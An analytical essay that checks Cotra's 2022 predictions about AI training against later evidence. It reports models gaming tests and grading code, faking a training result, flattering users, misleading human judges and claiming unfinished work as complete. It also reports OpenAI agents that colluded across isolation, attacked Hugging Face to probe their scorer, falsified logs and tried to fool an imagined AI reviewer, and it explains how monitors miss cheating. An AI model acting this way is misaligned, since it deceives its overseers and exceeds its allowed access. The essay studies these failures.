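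This is the best evidence so far that flawed tests can produce broad misalignment without a human grader to flatter. We can't infer much from it about how often that happens, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose environments where they would work. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So the reward alone didn't determine what the model learned. Whether the model had reason to think it was breaking the rules also seems to have mattered, which fits Cotra's emphasis on knowingly violating human intent. To improve the instructions, though, she suggested nearly the opposite, which was to ask Alex to act as a wise and ethical person would.

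Later in the experiment, Anthropic applied human feedback, which removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Cotra had similarly predicted that human feedback in general would remove the faults people could see.

OpenAI had a more serious case in its own training. By Rogero's account, its models exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other, and later had administrative control of it. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate. Some of this behavior probably raised their scores on training tasks, and if so, training reinforced it.

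The claim of "high risk" therefore holds for automated rewards with exploitable gaps, and the damage can spread beyond the task. But the footnote was about *fully* automated training, and nobody has shown that the claim holds there. R1-Zero is the nearest example, and the faults DeepSeek reported in it were bad style and mixed languages. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases show what automated rewards can do as part of a larger training programme.

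### Cheating in evaluations

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave an early account of models cheating in evaluations. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the task set-up. The models could recognise that users didn't want this, and they rejected such strategies when asked.

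METR also varied the instructions, and Rogero reproduces its table of results. The model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when told "Please do not cheat", 70% when told "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer would have intended. These percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests that METR made few attempts and that the rise to 95% may be chance. But an instruction that worked well would have noticeably lowered the rate even in a small sample.

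A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost useless. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same set-up. In one task the model obtained information about a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

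| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts gives such a wide interval because it leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also thought the wording of the tasks and prompts could affect how often a model cheats.

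METR didn't use its scorer to train any model, so these results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat from programmatic checks. Some circumstantial evidence does link cheating to training. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that nearly all the hacks it collects came from models with extensive reinforcement learning, and argues that this is no coincidence. One of these models, OpenAI's o1-preview, had to make a training script run faster without changing what it did. After several failures, o1-preview copied the original model and added random noise so that the result looked newly trained.

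Krakovna and colleagues expected stronger algorithms to find more loopholes, but results since then are mixed. Of the studies in Rogero's survey, one by the software company Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while *SpecBench* found less hacking as capability rose. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that behave properly on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. A stronger model could therefore cheat less on existing tasks but still cheat just as much on new, harder ones.

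### What people's approval rewarded

Human feedback also failed in the way the texts predicted. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its automated evaluations and trials with users had both given good results, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

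This is about as direct a confirmation as a commercial product could give that human feedback rewards pleasing people, although OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It doesn't confirm much about deception, because people noticed the problem within days, and a model can learn to praise users in the same way the boat learned to collect points, without modeling what they think.

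Testing the claim about misleading people required an experiment in which somebody knew the right answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, under a time limit, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training made the model more convincing but no better at answering the questions, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points. The researchers hadn't set out to teach the model to mislead, and the result could have occurred without the model intending to mislead anyone.

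Ordinary use offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes models that skip the harder parts of a large task, claim to have finished, and make the result look complete. This happened mostly on tasks that a program can't easily check. The author had not seen the models lie directly in an obviously intentional way, and they usually admitted that they hadn't finished when asked. The author blames how companies grade these hard-to-check tasks in training. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies knows whether people or AI models did the grading.

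Learned graders can also reward things that nobody likes. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained other models on some of those answers, so the mentions spread to those models. The error came from the reward model, and nobody would have predicted it from the biases of human evaluators.

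### What the models knew about their graders

In 2022 Cotra wrote in the *Appendices* that current models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game, which made it hard to name an experiment that would change her mind. By 2026 models had a good deal of both. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, when searching the web for answers to test questions, sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times. In an experiment that Rogero also summarises, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained beliefs into OpenAI's o3 about what users wanted and what the grading algorithm preferred. When the two conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, and this preference was stronger later in training.

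The most detailed evidence comes from the attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI let three outside researchers, including Cotra, who invented Alex, study the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

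Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit couldn't do what the task required. Within hours they knew how to produce the right answer without doing the task, but they kept going because they had read about the benchmark and believed that an AI model would also read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Most of their later work went into trying to fool this second grader. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified records of the agents' actions, all on a small scale.

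As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the second check, so the agents' first exploit would have worked. The agents had a detailed theory of their grader, but it was wrong about whether this check was on, which was the point that mattered most to them.

Cotra's prediction that models would understand how they are graded was therefore right about their effort to do so, even where they reached false conclusions. In this case, a program graded the agents by comparing answers, and they tried to hide their cheating from an AI reviewer they had imagined. The phrase "human evaluators" easily covers that behaviour if read generally, but not if read literally.

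Other details fit the story of Alex less well. Alex pursues its own reward, but some of these agents agreed to experiments that might ruin their own scores so that the others could learn something. Many of them thought they no longer had a chance of scoring well, so they had little to lose, and at least one backed out. The agents also didn't try hard to look safe to people, whereas Alex would have waited to misbehave.

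The agents cared about their score even though it could no longer change them. In an interview for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said that an AI that tried only when it believed it was in training would be useless, and its developers would have discarded it. She also said that training may have rewarded some parts of the plan, such as setting up a message board, but couldn't have rewarded the whole plan, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. Both points are reasonable, though in a case this complicated we can't separate what the agents had learned from what they worked out on the spot.

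### Did the texts stress the wrong grader?

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) discusses the investigation and lists five things Cotra had got wrong beforehand. One was the agents' motive, which she had assumed was to get the answer keys. Another was how willing agents were to take risks for each other. The essay doesn't mention her 2022 post or assess her earlier forecasts.

A critic could use Cotra's account against her 2022 post. She told her interviewer that in the records she studied, the agents "barely even thought about humans". They studied the scorer thoroughly and acted sensibly to avoid suspicion when a person was directly in their way, but they didn't plan around people. A reader of the 2022 post who wanted to prepare for July 2026 would have trained evaluators to resist manipulation and mixed reviewers with different biases. It would have been more useful to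 check whether the tasks were possible and to isolate the machines properly. Cotra had also rated attacks on the reward machinery as more speculative than exploiting people's biases, but in the best-documented incident so far, the agents attacked the machinery first.

However, Cotra had included automated signals in the training method she described, and she conceded in a footnote that they were dangerous. Her *Appendices* described an AI tampering with the evaluators' software and with the log of its own actions. She had also discussed flattery, which later appeared in GPT-4o. The agents may have ignored people only because of what they happened to read. Cotra thinks that if the paper about the benchmark had said that humans check the transcripts, as they do at METR, the agents would probably have started equally ambitious projects to fool those humans. She points out that the same models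 give people advice about their mothers and understand people well enough.

That is a guess, because nobody has run the experiment. OpenAI had shut down the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't test it again in the same situation with a different description of the grader. If the guess is right, the 2022 texts used human graders mostly as an example. If it's wrong, and models trained largely on programmatic checks pay little attention to people, the texts misjudged what such models would try to influence, which would matter to anyone deciding where to put safeguards.

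In my view the texts come out better as an account of the danger than as a guide to where it would first appear.

A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggested, as a simpler explanation than rogue agents, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information helped. This explains the persistence. But the agents with impossible tasks spent days trying to get the scorer to register a success, which is closer to Cotra's idea of playing the training game than to excessive zeal on behalf of the user.

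Redwood Research explicitly connects models' drive to look successful to the older texts. It thinks a stronger version of this drive could lead to a takeover like those in Cotra's 2022 post and Christiano's story about cameras and falsified accounts, as models come to pursue a broader and longer-term idea of reward. It doesn't think current models have coherent goals of that kind, and attributes their behaviour to a mix of habits that did well in training.

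### Are automated cases just easier to catch?

Most known cases involve scores computed by a program, but that may partly reflect which cases people can detect. Suppose a model cheats in 20 out of 100 tasks graded by tests and misleads its reader in 20 out of 100 tasks graded by people. If people catch 80% of the cheating by reading logs but notice only 10% of the misleading answers, the published record will contain 16 cases from tests and 2 from human grading, and tests will wrongly appear eight times as vulnerable.

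There is good reason to expect this gap, because an altered test file leaves a trace that an engineer can find later, while someone who has been successfully misled has nothing to report. Wen and colleagues could measure the effect only because they had the correct answers. A Redwood Research report found that AI reviewers missed cheating much more often when they weren't told to look for it, and sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even when told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Its author thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but that similar ones would very likely persist on work that experts disagree about and programs can't check.

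Detection can't explain the whole pattern. Companies also moved much of their training to programmatic checks, so there were more such rewards to game. The July transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, which showed what the agents were ignoring as well as what they were doing. If the agents had been plotting against human reviewers, some of that should have appeared in their reasoning. However, the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. One of those agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and Cotra admits that the investigators would have had trouble noticing if it had held back the worst.

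Attempts to remove cheating can widen the gap. Suppose 100 training runs contain cheating and a monitor catches 90 of them. If the company discards those 90 and trains on the rest, the only cheating it rewards is the kind its monitor misses. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra warned against this and recommended that companies instead repair or remove the tasks that reward cheating. OpenAI researchers had already found, in work that Rogero cites, that models could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking when the reward depended partly on a monitor's verdict on their written reasoning.

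METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because a company that notices crude cheating is more likely to notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.
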